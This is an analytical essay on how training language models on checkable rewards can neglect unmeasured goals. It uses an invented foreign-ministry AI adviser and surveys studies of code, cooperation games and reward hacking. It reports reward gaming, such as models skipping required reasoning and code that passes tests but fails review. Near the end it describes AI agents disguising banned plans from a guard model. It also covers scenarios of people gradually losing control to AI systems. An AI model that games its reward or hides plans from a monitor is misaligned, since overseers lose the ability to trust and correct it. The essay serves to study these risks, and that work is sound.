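Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that side effects like these can be avoided and also occur with other kinds of training. When they compared finished models on factual questions, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 unanswered. A version trained with reinforcement learning left 63 unanswered, but a version trained to imitate worked solutions left 76, so imitation was enough to remove nearly all the abstentions.

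Verifiable rewards may still be partly responsible. The solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek had trained with such rewards, so the imitator may have copied a habit that those rewards created.

The results for DeepSeek's own larger models are more favourable. R1 left 81 questions unanswered, compared with 480 for its predecessor V3, but on questions that both attempted it was more accurate (34.6% against 27.5%) and better calibrated (an error of 0.317 against 0.496). On the questions that R1 attempted and V3 had declined, R1's accuracy was only modest. Whether attempting those questions is an improvement depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer, and in a border crisis a wrong answer could do great harm.

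Tu and colleagues also find that several reported gains from RLVR shrink or disappear when the original model gets the same prompts and number of attempts. They still consider RLVR effective where answers can be checked.

### Cooperation in economic games

The largest differences between models with and without this kind of training come from *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025), which compared finished models and didn't vary the training itself. The models played a *public goods game*, in which each of four players keeps some money or puts it into a pool that is doubled and shared equally. A player gets back only half of what it puts in, so each player earns more by keeping the money, but all four earn more if everyone contributes than if no one does.

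The table shows how often each model contributed in 100 single games. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and developers generally train them with reinforcement learning.

| Developer | Model without reasoning | Reasoning model or mode |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 96 | o1: 20 |
| Google | Gemini-2.0-Flash: 100 | Flash-Thinking: 2 |
| DeepSeek | V3: 23 | R1: 0 |
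| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 99 | with extended thinking: 93 |

When the game lasted ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points and groups of four o1 players earned 740.

Rewards for right answers may not be what made the models selfish, since the models in each pair may differ in many other ways. Li and Shirado also produced a similar drop in contributions without any training. When they had GPT-4o work through the decision in 15 steps, it contributed 33% of the time instead of 96%, so reasoning at length was apparently enough to cause a drop. Keeping the money is also the textbook choice for a self-interested player in a single game, so the reasoning models may simply have treated the game as a problem to solve.

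*CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) makes a closer comparison, using seven lines of open models that developers had published at three stages: after learning to predict text, after imitating example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played one another for 200 rounds. In the public goods game with the most favourable payoffs, cooperation was 60% at the first stage, 43% after imitation and 42% after the further training.

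The later models also cooperated less when they could see more of the past. Averaged over six games, showing players the last forty rounds instead of the last two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point at the first stage, 8 points after imitation training and 11 points after the last stage. Most of the increase in this effect came before any training with rewards. The last stage also mostly used people's or models' preferences between answers, not checkable results, so the study provides little evidence about RLVR in either direction.

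The reward clearly matters when models are trained on the game itself. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on the players' combined score became cooperative, while copies trained on uncombined scores became partners that others had to guard against.

### Code that passes the tests and still gets rejected

Programming allows a direct comparison between an automatic check and the judgement of people who will have to maintain the code. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, scores a proposed fix by running tests. Maintainers decide what enters a project's code. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three of these projects. The changes came from five models, the newest of which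 was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without being told which ones these were. They accepted only 68% of them, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided every result by 68%, so a model would score 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its changes.

After this adjustment, the models' merge rates (the share of problems for which maintainers would accept the fix) were about 24 percentage points below their test scores. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

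The maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes show that the gap has two causes. They rejected some changes for being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests don't measure. They rejected others for breaking other code or not fixing the problem, which means the tests had passed bad work.

METR did not vary how the models were trained, so the study can't show that training on tests caused the gap. METR also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, whereas newer models might be expected to write worse code if such training were displacing quality. Test scores rose about 9.6 points a year faster than merge rates, but when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so it could easily be chance.

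METR also does not claim that the models are incapable of passing review. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after feedback. METR thinks better prompting would likely fix many of the problems and notes that newer models might do better.

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, an earlier and smaller study, provides limited evidence about how code quality relates to passing tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks and passed the tests 38% of the time, but none of the 15 changes that METR's staff read was ready to use. Poor formatting appeared in 75% of the changes that passed and 73% of those that failed, and missing documentation was also common in both groups. If this held in a larger sample, rewarding passes would neither encourage nor discourage good formatting, which would make it an omitted quality rather than a displaced one. But these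 figures include only four passing changes, so another sample could give quite different results.

METR hypothesized in the same study that RLVR might make models better at tasks that a program can score than at tasks that it can't. It also saw the model make decent progress on the softer goals, and thought that performance on them might be improving at a similar pace to performance on the scorable tasks, but from a lower starting point.

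### Progress on tasks that are hard to score

METR later reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), that models are getting better at hard-to-score tasks as well as at those with checkable answers. The simple prediction that RLVR will leave everything else to stagnate is therefore wrong. Part of the reason for this progress may be that the tasks are complementary, in Holmström and Milgrom's sense that work on one makes the other easier. A model that learns to find its own mistakes in a proof can probably use some of that skill in an essay. Developers also train their models in other ways, so the progress may not come from RLVR.

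Progress can still be uneven. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, finds a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI points out that answers in these fields are easy to check and that developers have deliberately aimed their training at them. It adds that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify.

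Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work because evaluators need tasks that a machine can mark as a success or a failure. Naam cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which AI handles much shorter tasks than benchmark-based forecasts would suggest. The choice of test tasks could produce such a gap even if training had neglected nothing. To separate the effect of training from the effect of task choice, a developer would have to train two copies of a large model, one with more RLVR than the other, and have people judge both on work that neither copy's reward had covered.

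## A foreign-policy adviser trained on verifiable results

The foreign ministry's adviser is invented, because governments disclose little about how they use AI in diplomacy. Pozniak and Sania report that AI systems are already used in foreign-policy work and that many of the first uses look administrative. They describe no government that trains a model on diplomatic results. States have strategic reasons to hide which tasks they give to AI, and the companies that supply it have commercial reasons to keep quiet about its failures.

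Public research offers little help in predicting what the ministry's adviser would do. Pozniak and Sania found five evaluations of real-world statecraft, which cover the safety of military decision support, how models and human experts play wargames, escalation in simulated crises, bias over disputed territory, and the balance between interests and ethics. None of them is about the effect of a reward, so any prediction has to rely on economic models and on experiments in fields such as mathematics.

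### Checking the steps that lead to a decision

Diplomats have no fixed list of moves, and a negotiation can dissolve the institution that enforces its rules. A government may also want security, legitimacy, economic advantage and its own political survival at once, so Pozniak and Sania consider defining success "partly a political act". A designer who decides how many points a troop withdrawal is worth relative to a trade deal is therefore making a foreign-policy decision, perhaps without realizing it.

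The results of a diplomatic decision may take years to appear and rarely have a single cause, so Pozniak and Sania would check the steps that lead to the decision. They divide the work into tasks small enough to judge: mapping who wants what, spotting signs of escalation, drawing up options, reviewing draft language, and tracking whether the parties keep an agreement. An evaluator can check whether a list of options includes one that avoids escalation, or whether a compliance report cites its sources and addresses conflicts between them. Experts judge the work that a program can't, and an official takes responsibility at each stage.

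They propose this for testing AI systems. If a designer used the same checks as rewards, the checks would become performance measures and create distortions of their own. The model described earlier learned to pad its explanations of access rules because a program was checking its reasons. Getting each part of the analysis right doesn't guarantee good advice either, since an adviser can identify every party's interests correctly and still prefer the option that produces a signed agreement.

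### Four goals, two of them measured

Suppose the ministry's designer rewards results anyway. The ministry values four goals equally: keeping the neighbour's troops away from the border, trade, trust and resilience. The designer can measure only the first two, troops through satellite photographs and trade through cleared payments. The adviser's recommendations divide 100 units of officials' time among the four goals. Spending *e* units on a goal produces 2√*e* of value, so the first units spent on each goal achieve the most. The best division gives each goal 25 units and produces a total value of 40.

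In Wang and Huang's application of the multitask model to AI, *λ* is how strongly the reward influences the system's behaviour, and 1 − *λ* is how strongly its internalised goals do. Suppose the reward gives each measured goal its true weight, 1, so that its only flaw is omitting two goals. The adviser then acts as if each measured goal had weight 1 and each unmeasured goal had weight 1 − *λ*. With this value function, it divides its time in proportion to the squares of these weights. At *λ* = 0.5 the squares are 1, 1, 0.25 and 0.25, so each measured goal gets 40 units of time and each unmeasured goal gets 10.

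| Pull of the reward, *λ* | Time on each measured goal | Time on each unmeasured goal | Measured score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 10 | 25.3 | 37.9 |
| 0.9 | 49.5 | 0.5 | 28.1 | 31.0 |
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 28.3 | 28.3 |

The measured score rises in every row while the total value falls, so a designer who sees only the score will think that training is going well. At *λ* = 0.5, trust and resilience get 60% less time, but the total value has fallen by only 5%, because the remaining hours are the most productive ones and the other two goals have gained. Most of the loss comes later, as trust and resilience lose their last few hours. An adviser that optimizes only its reward still delivers 71% of the best possible value.

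### Which of Wang and Huang's claims hold

Wang and Huang's central result is that an agent neglects whatever its evaluation leaves out. Their proof is sound for goals that draw on one budget and don't otherwise affect each other. They accept that the agent neglects an unmeasured goal less when work on a measured one also advances it, as better reading improved pupils' science in India. They also claim that some neglect will remain unless the two goals move together perfectly, but they don't prove it.

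They also offer designers a *distortion index*, which is the weight the system acts on divided by the true weight. For an unmeasured goal it is 1 − *λ*. For a measured goal with true weight *w* and reward weight *r*, it is

*D* = *λ*·*r*/*w* + (1 − *λ*)

A designer can often calculate *r* directly from the reward model, which an employer can rarely do for the incentives in a human workplace. Ranking goals by *D* then shows which are most at risk before anyone uses the system. The ranking works for the adviser, whose goals of trust and resilience come last.

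Another rule in the paper does not work. Wang and Huang state that a measured goal gets more effort than it should only if *D* is above 1, which requires the reward to overvalue it. But in the table, *D* is 1 for both measured goals, and each gains time. If the designer sets the reward weights 10% too low, *D* is 0.95 at *λ* = 0.5. Under the rule, each measured goal would then get less than 25 units, but the adviser spends 39 on each. Since the total time is fixed, a goal gains time whenever its index is high compared with the others. In this example, it gains if its index is above the square root of the average squared index, about 0.76. Any positive reward on the two measured goals draws some time away from the other two, though a smaller reward draws away less. A designer who trusted the published rule might therefore wrongly think that slightly undervaluing treaties was enough to prevent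 an excess of them.

The most alarming claim concerns AI systems that use tools, such as a database of cables, a translation program or a trade simulator. Wang and Huang argue that as a system gets more tools, the share of its work that anyone evaluates falls towards zero and reward hacking grows without bound. They assume that *T* tools create at least

*N* = *T* + *α*·*T*(*T* − 1)/2

qualities worth checking, one for each tool and one for each pair that interacts, where *α* is the fraction of pairs that do. If every pair interacts and the designer can afford five checks per tool, ten tools create 55 qualities and the designer checks 50 of them. A hundred tools create 5,050, and the designer checks 500.

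They defend the assumption of quadratic growth by comparing it with the number of communication channels between software modules. The assumption may overstate how much checking is needed, because a single test that figures are copied correctly from one tool to another could cover hundreds of pairs.

The step from low coverage to severe distortion is weaker still. Wang and Huang base it on their central result, which shows only that leaving something out causes some loss. If the adviser's example had many goals instead of four, with *λ* = 0.9, the ministry would lose 23% of the best possible value when the designer measured half of them and 42% when a tenth were measured. But the loss would fall back to 23% with one goal in a hundred measured, and to only 4% with one in a thousand, because a single rewarded goal takes up just 9% of the time.

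The conclusion would hold if the designer raised the remaining reward weights so that they always added up to the value of all the goals. In that case, the ministry loses 89% when one goal in a hundred is measured. The paper doesn't make this assumption, though it may be the more natural one, since *λ* is meant to describe how strongly the reward drives the system, whatever the reward covers.

Wang and Huang also dismiss a single overall score for everything an agent does, because they argue that one number can control only one direction among many qualities. But in Baker's model of a distorted performance measure, a single number is enough if it controls the right direction, as the measure (3, 4) did when it produced the full surplus. The difficulty is finding a scorer who can see trust and resilience well enough to include them.

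### When an omitted goal can fall without limit

If an adviser only divides up officials' time, the worst it can do to trust is ignore it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an agent that can also use up things its designer forgot to mention. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources prevent them all from increasing without limit. A robot changes the world step by step to raise a proxy that covers only some of these attributes.

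They first prove that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a measured attribute, and score better, so the process would not have settled.

That may not be a disaster. In their illustration, the designer of a content recommendation system values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100. If none of them can fall below zero, the best total is 20, with 5 of each, while a system that maximizes only the first two reaches a total of 14.1, with about 7.1 of each. This is 71% of the best, the same share as in the last row of the adviser's table, because the two examples are mathematically the same apart from scale.

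Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two further conditions, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually makes the person worse off without limit. First, however low one sets the standard for "tolerable", the states that are both possible and at least tolerable must form a bounded set. This means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or intolerable. Second, at least one attribute that the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough. The first condition holds, for example, if attributes contribute separately to value and to resource use, each always uses at least some minimum of resources, and the value gained per unit of resources falls towards zero as an attribute grows.

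Suppose the adviser can win agreements by threats, and each point of agreement lowers trust by one point. Let *m* points of agreement be worth 10√*m* to the ministry and each point of trust be worth 1. At 25 points of agreement, the ministry is better off by 25 (50 − 25). At 100 points it is no better off than at the start, and at 400 it is 200 worse off. The adviser's score rises throughout. If trust could fall by only 25 points, the adviser would have to stop at the point where the ministry is best off. If trust can fall by 400, nothing in the reward stops the adviser before trust has fallen that far.

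Foreign policy meets some of these conditions. Relations between states can deteriorate into war, so trust can fall very low. An adviser could also sacrifice some goals that its reward omits for gains that its reward measures, for instance by recommending that the government sell its grain reserve to a neighbour for a payment that clears this year.

But the model assumes that reducing one attribute always allows more of another, and trust probably doesn't work that way below a certain point. A neighbour that doesn't trust the ministry at all will stop signing agreements, which will lower the adviser's score. The theorem fits better where the party that loses trust is not the one signing the agreements, such as an ally whose interests the adviser trades away.

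The proof also requires that the robot pursue the proxy to the end and that nobody ever change the proxy, whereas the ministry retrains its adviser every few months and its officials can refuse advice. The NeurIPS conference, which accepted the paper, published a review summary that praised the formal treatment but recorded doubts about how far the results apply to current systems. The ministry can use the theorem to look for dangerous omissions, which are the things left out of the proxy that the adviser can sacrifice to improve its measured results.

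### Four ways the advice could drift

Officials would see only the adviser's recommendations, not weights or units of time. The bias could enter these recommendations through the choice of goals, the time horizon, the treatment of private understandings and the behaviour of other states. These are inferences from the theory, without direct evidence from a working adviser.

An official might ask how to improve relations with the neighbour over the coming year. The question doesn't define improvement, and training has favoured interpretations that lead to verifiable results, such as a withdrawal or a payment. The adviser therefore suggests a fisheries agreement, a customs deal and a mutual pullback from the border. All three may be sensible, and the official may not notice that the list omits a regular private meeting between the two foreign ministers.

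Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, describes how this kind of selection shifted power in imperial China. Under the Tang dynasty, palace officials who had begun as messengers came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. The emperor kept the right to decide everything but lost much of his control over what he was deciding about. Niu thinks AI systems that retrieve documents, summarise them and draft options could put today's officials in a similar position. The supporting statistics are ambiguous, because countries with more capable and more digital administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures between 2016 and 2024, which could mean that they hid failures better or that fewer occurred.

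The adviser would also undervalue benefits that arrive after its results have been scored, such as the damage that the flood barrier prevents in year 12, and favour bargains whose losses come late. Suppose the neighbour offers to withdraw a division this year, which is worth 10 to the ministry, in exchange for a fishing ground that the ministry will hand over in five years, a loss of 15. The bargain loses 5 overall, but an adviser scored over two years is credited with 10. Elected governments are already tempted by such bargains, so officials may welcome the advice.

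The adviser would push to turn private understandings into signed agreements, even when the attempt would probably destroy them. For example, the neighbour's leader could have quietly agreed to keep patrols away from a disputed river. The understanding is worth 10 to the ministry and has an 80% chance of lasting, so its expected value is 8. If the ministry insists on a signed agreement, it has a 30% chance of getting one, worth 12. Otherwise the leader denies everything and the patrols return, so insisting has an expected value of only 3.6. But if the adviser's reward is 10 for a signed agreement and nothing for a private one, it expects a reward of 3 if the ministry insists and 0 if the ministry leaves things alone.

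Sometimes the adviser would be right to want a written agreement, because private promises are easier to break and a new government may not know of them. But it would want one even when it wasn't needed. In Moscow in October 1962, such an adviser would have urged Khrushchev to hold out for the letter that Robert Kennedy handed back. If the rule also subtracted points for visible concessions, the adviser would seek public gains and private concessions.

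Other governments would adapt too. The designer chose withdrawals and payments because a neighbour can't fake them, but a neighbour can still offer them in exchange for concessions. Suppose a friendly neighbour loses 1 by withdrawing and a hostile neighbour loses 8, while either gains 5 if its friendliness is believed. Only the friendly neighbour withdraws, so the withdrawal is a costly signal. Now suppose that, to get more withdrawals, the adviser recommends rewarding each one with a concession worth 4. Withdrawing now brings a gain of 9, which exceeds the hostile neighbour's loss of 8, so it withdraws as well. The satellite photographs of the withdrawal are genuine, but they are no longer evidence of the neighbour's intentions, and a hostile neighbour can send its division back after collecting the concession.

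The neighbour could even move troops forward just to have something to withdraw. If marching a division to the border and back costs 3 and the concession is worth 4, the neighbour gains 1 from every round, and the adviser's record shows a success each time. The same trick might work on several governments. Pozniak and Sania point out that ministries and their allies may depend on the same suppliers and families of models, so a weakness in one adviser may exist in many.

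Each of these recommendations could be defended on its own, so the drift would show only across a large number of them. A designer can collect that many more easily from an AI adviser than from a human one. If training had reduced the share of recommendations for private talks from 50% to 40%, the designer would need about 390 recommendations from the model before training and 390 from the model after training to detect the change reliably. The model can produce these in an afternoon, but somebody still has to decide what the right share is.

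### Does better machine learning widen the gap?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a broader version of this argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). If someone wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, they can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob and search for an action that will sway him. Neither method will help Bob judge whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because no quick test shows whether he is right. Goals that are easy to measure already have an advantage, and Christiano expects machine learning to increase it by letting people try vast numbers of strategies.

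The ministry's adviser could test ten thousand negotiating positions against a simulated neighbour to see which ones lead to a signed agreement, but it has no comparable way to test whether a friendship between countries will survive a crisis.

In Christiano's scenario, companies, police forces and legislatures come to depend on systems like this. For a while, people notice when a proxy fails and improve it. As the systems grow more complex, people can no longer fix the proxies by reasoning unaided, and fixing them also requires trial and error towards something measurable. People gradually lose the ability to steer society, even though they may be getting richer.

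Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make a similar claim about costs in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. Computing power keeps reducing the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result depends on scarce human time. They predict a growing "measurability gap" between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check. They also recognise that AI makes more things measurable by turning unstructured material into data. A ministry could use it to compare decades of cables with what each government later did, to learn which private assurances tend to be sincere. The gap widens only if the ability to act grows faster than the ability to check, and Catalini and colleagues derive this faster growth from assumptions about the two costs.

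The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that Christiano's fears don't fit the research on principals and agents. Economists have found many things that make agents harder to manage, such as hidden actions and noisy results, but greater intelligence isn't one of them. They usually model agents as perfectly rational and still predict only modest losses. Hanson expects losses to grow roughly in proportion to what the agents achieve. He doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch would be worse off choosing more capable people to run the kingdom.

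The adviser's example supports him. If a better adviser made officials four times as productive, giving them the equivalent of 400 units of time instead of 100, every value in the table would double. At *λ* = 0.9 the ministry would get 62, which is about 22% below the new maximum but twice what it got before. But in Baker's model, an adviser produced a smaller surplus when it could tell which government would sign quickly than when it couldn't. A better-informed agent served the principal worse in that case, although both advisers were better than none.

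Explaining catastrophe requires a different kind of model. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) examine an agent that pursues a fixed objective defined by outcomes. They prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe, while one that acts at random is safe and one of limited ability can be valuable. The conditions include that skilled pursuit of an arbitrary objective would turn out far worse than acting at random, and that the designer can't supply the enormous amount of information needed to specify a safe objective.

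The disagreement with Hanson therefore depends largely on what the agent can do. Economists usually give the agent a known list of actions, so it can't surprise the principal with a clever new one. An adviser that chooses among familiar diplomatic moves is similar to that agent, while one that can invent moves or act without an official's approval is closer to Marklund and colleagues' agent.

In another reply, *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, Stuart Armstrong argued that Hanson's reasoning assumes there are institutions that can stop agents from abusing their power. The child monarch is safe with a brilliant regent only if someone can restrain the regent. This matters less for an adviser that only makes recommendations, as long as officials can still do without it.

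*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions whether people would fail to notice the problem. It gives the example of George Dantzig, who invented a fast method for solving optimisation problems in the 1940s and used it to plan his own diet. The computer's first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he ruled out vinegar, the next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day, and he eventually went back to common sense. The post argues that people generally try a new method widely, see where it fails and stop using it there.

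Dantzig could see that a menu with 500 gallons of vinegar was absurd, and he could reject it. The ministry's officials can also reject advice, but a fisheries treaty does not look absurd. It may be a good treaty whose only fault is that it took the place of something better.

The same post asked why nobody had seen the problem by the end of the 2010s, and why measurability should matter more than other limits of machine learning, such as its need for large datasets. Evidence has since appeared on both sides. Models trained only on right answers did stop answering "I don't know", but METR has found models improving at tasks that are hard to score. Better models may learn from fewer examples, but they don't by themselves give a designer a better reward. The two limits are hard to separate in foreign policy, because a country has few crises to learn from and can't measure much of what happened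 in them.

Noticing a problem may not be enough to correct it. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) lists reasons why a society might stay on a bad path. An organisation that gives up its AI may fall behind competitors that keep theirs. People who profit from the systems will lobby to protect them. And for a long time it may be unclear whether anything is wrong, because the available measures will be improving. A foreign ministry could face all of this on a small scale. Its rivals are using similar advisers, its minister can announce a record number of agreements, and officials who feel that relations have grown colder have no figures to support their view.

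Christiano wrote in the comments on his post that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, and that he was imagining the most likely ways they might fail. Carl Shulman replied that such a partial failure would be unstable. If people have AI systems fairly well aligned with their wishes, he expects them to use those systems to build better ones and undo most of the damage. If they can no longer undo it, he expects them to lose nearly all control over the future. The ministry is better placed than the society Christiano imagined because it can replace its adviser whenever it likes. To do so in time, it needs officials who still know the neighbouring capital well enough to disagree with the advice.

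## Ways to protect goals that cannot be verified

If the ministry's designer rewards only withdrawals, treaties and payments, the neighbour can't train the adviser with compliments, but trust, resilience and quiet diplomacy go unrewarded. Economists and AI researchers have suggested several ways to protect these goals, but some of them give the neighbour a new way to influence the reward. That can do more harm than fooling the adviser into one bad recommendation, because the adviser may repeat the mistake in every similar case.

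### Training less hard on the reward

The designer can keep the reward as it is and limit how far training moves the model, for example by stopping early or penalising movement away from the original model. In the earlier four-goal example, halving the pull of the reward cut the ministry's loss from 29% to 5%.

Capping the reward also limits how far training can reduce behaviour that the reward ignores. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, prove that the limit on how far a model can move from its original behaviour depends on the highest reward an answer can earn, multiplied by how strongly the training favours higher rewards. Suppose the original adviser recommends a patient visit in half of its answers, and every answer earns between 0 and 1. At a training strength of 1, visits can't fall below 27% of answers, even if every other answer wins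 a treaty and no visit does. At a strength of 3, the minimum is only 5%.

The penalty preserves the original model's faults as well as its strengths. In Wang and colleagues' example, a model gives a left-leaning response to a political question 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the neutral response at 2 and the left-leaning one at 1. Training on those values with a penalty strength of 1 raises the neutral share only to 23%. If the designer exaggerates the difference by rewarding the neutral response with 3 and the left-leaning one with 0, the neutral share rises to 69%. The best capped reward always exaggerates in this way, giving the maximum reward to every response above a certain value and nothing to those below it.

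An adviser trained on published accounts of the Cuban missile crisis may initially overrate threats, and a penalty would help preserve that bias. Exaggerating the reward would correct the bias only if the designer knew which recommendations were better. If the reward counts treaties and ignores trust, exaggerating it makes the neglect of trust worse.

Under lighter training, compliments still earn no reward, so the neighbour gains no new way to influence it. Lighter training also weakens the neighbour's remaining tricks, such as moving troops forward just to withdraw them, because the adviser responds less to each success. However, an adviser that trusted friendly assurances too easily before training will learn more slowly to doubt them.

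### One model to win agreements and someone else to guard trust

Holmström and Milgrom's advice to separate measurable tasks from hard-to-measure ones is easy to follow when the tasks can be done separately. For example, an AI rewarded for results can negotiate customs rules while emergency planners on fixed salaries look after the grain reserve. But when a deadline gets a treaty signed and also loses some goodwill, both effects come from one decision. Chaigneau and Sahuguet model decisions of this kind, which a firm can't split between two people.

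The person or model guarding trust then needs the power to reject proposals. Suppose the adviser proposes ten agreements, each worth 3 to the ministry, and four of them also do 5 worth of damage to trust. Accepting all ten yields a net 10, and a perfect guard would raise this to 18. A guard who rejects three of the four harmful agreements and one of the six harmless ones would still raise it to 13.

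In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used a similar arrangement. They had AI agents search for ways to train faults such as deception out of small language models. The agents' score measured only the fault, but a separate evaluator disqualified any method that left the model clearly worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. The winning methods largely preserved those abilities, but Chen and colleagues warn that the methods may have damaged abilities that nobody tested.

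Before each run, another model acted as a guard, reading the agents' code and rejecting methods that broke the rules. In eight of 1,601 cases, an agent tried to disguise a banned plan. One reasoned that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern". None of the eight methods ranked in the top three. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. If the ministry's adviser earned reward only for proposals that its guard approved, training would favour whatever the guard tended to miss.

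A neighbour could also try to influence the officials who protect these goals. If it claims that a proposal it dislikes has hurt the friendship, the official responsible for the friendship will take the claim seriously and may veto the proposal. Only that proposal is lost, as long as the designer doesn't use the official's vetoes as training data. Replacing the official with a second model would stop the neighbour from using dinners and flattery, but the designer would then have to decide what to reward that model for.

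### Bonuses based on a supervisor's opinion

Employers often correct a distorted measure by adding their own judgement. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) describes Lincoln Electric, a welding equipment maker that paid workers by the piece. In a typical year, half of a worker's pay came from a bonus based on management's judgement of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. At the food company Heinz, by contrast, division managers got a bonus only if earnings rose from the year before. They produced steady growth by shifting the dates of shipments and paying for services in advance.

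No court can enforce a bonus that depends on an opinion, so a firm can save money by pretending the worker did badly. In Baker and colleagues' model, the firm keeps its word only if the future benefit of being trusted is worth more than the bonus. If it cheats once, workers never believe it again, and it has to rely on the objective measure alone.

Suppose a success is worth $100,000 to the firm, and a worker who makes the ideal effort has a 25% chance of a success each year, for a yearly surplus of $12,500. A bonus of $100,000 for each success, as judged by the firm, would lead the worker to make that effort. The table compares a poor objective measure (*σ*ₚ = 1 in Baker's terms) with a good one (*σ*ₚ = 0.5). The firm discounts the future at 5% a year.

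| Objective measure | Yearly surplus from the measure alone | Yearly gain from honest judgement | Present value of that gain | Bonus saved by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | $6,250 | $6,250 | $125,000 | $100,000 |
| Good | $10,000 | $2,500 | $50,000 | $100,000 |

With the poor measure, the firm pays the bonus and gets the full $12,500. With the good measure, it would rather break its promise to pay, and with these numbers it would do the same for any smaller bonus. The workers know this, so the firm gets only $10,000. The better measure costs the firm $2,500 a year because it makes trust less necessary. The opposite can happen if the firm couldn't profitably employ the workers on the objective measure alone, because a better measure then makes the relationship more valuable and the promise easier to believe.

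The ministry's designer doesn't have this problem, because a language model doesn't work for a promised bonus. The judge's accuracy matters more, but Baker and colleagues first assume that the firm judges perfectly and leave biased supervisors for later work.

The second model is more useful to a designer worried about manipulation. The firm rewards only the objective measure, but decides afterwards how much each result counts. In the example of the two governments, an ambassador could count signatures from the failing government at half their value and those from the secure one at double. The adviser would then spend five hours on the first and ten on the second, which produces the full surplus of 31.25 instead of 20. The ambassador only needs to know in hindsight which government was secure. A charming neighbour might get a signature counted at double its value instead of half, but charm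 would earn nothing without a signature.

This doesn't help with goals that have no measure to adjust, such as a friendship that hasn't yet produced an agreement. For those goals, the judge has to score the adviser's recommendation directly.

### Written rubrics and AI judges

An ambassador can't read thousands of recommendations, so developers increasingly write a rubric listing what a good answer should contain and have a language model check each point. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a model this way produced better medical answers than training it on a single overall score that a language model gave each answer. A foreign-policy rubric might include whether a recommendation considers a private approach, or how it would affect the neighbour's confidence in the ministry.

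A rubric can also subtract points for known tricks. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, trained models on multiple-choice medical questions. Models trained on right answers alone had been skipping the reasoning they were supposed to show, or putting it in the wrong place, so the researchers added a penalty for each trick. To detect skipped reasoning, for instance, a program measures how closely the text resembles phrases such as "the correct answer is". The researchers report less reward hacking with good accuracy. But they designed the penalties after seeing the tricks, and a designer can't penalize a trick nobody has noticed. A model could also satisfy the foreign-policy rubric by adding a polite sentence about confidence to the same fisheries treaty.

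AI judges can be far too generous. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), which tests whether models can recognise poor research proposals, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B approved every proposal that experts rated sound but caught only 5.4% of those they rated unsound. When instructed to be more aggressive, it caught 55.6% of the unsound proposals but wrongly rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. That model dates from 2024, but newer ones also struggle to judge research.

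Two studies of AI safety research, both from August 2026 and both with authors at Anthropic, show how much this work depends on having something to measure. Chen and colleagues had agents work on ten faults, including sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and hiding uncertainty, each with three to five public tests. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing methods and checking how the methods scored.

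For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults, and the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' best method came from roughly 150 attempts.

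In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet's best version of the model scored 65% on a simulated audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

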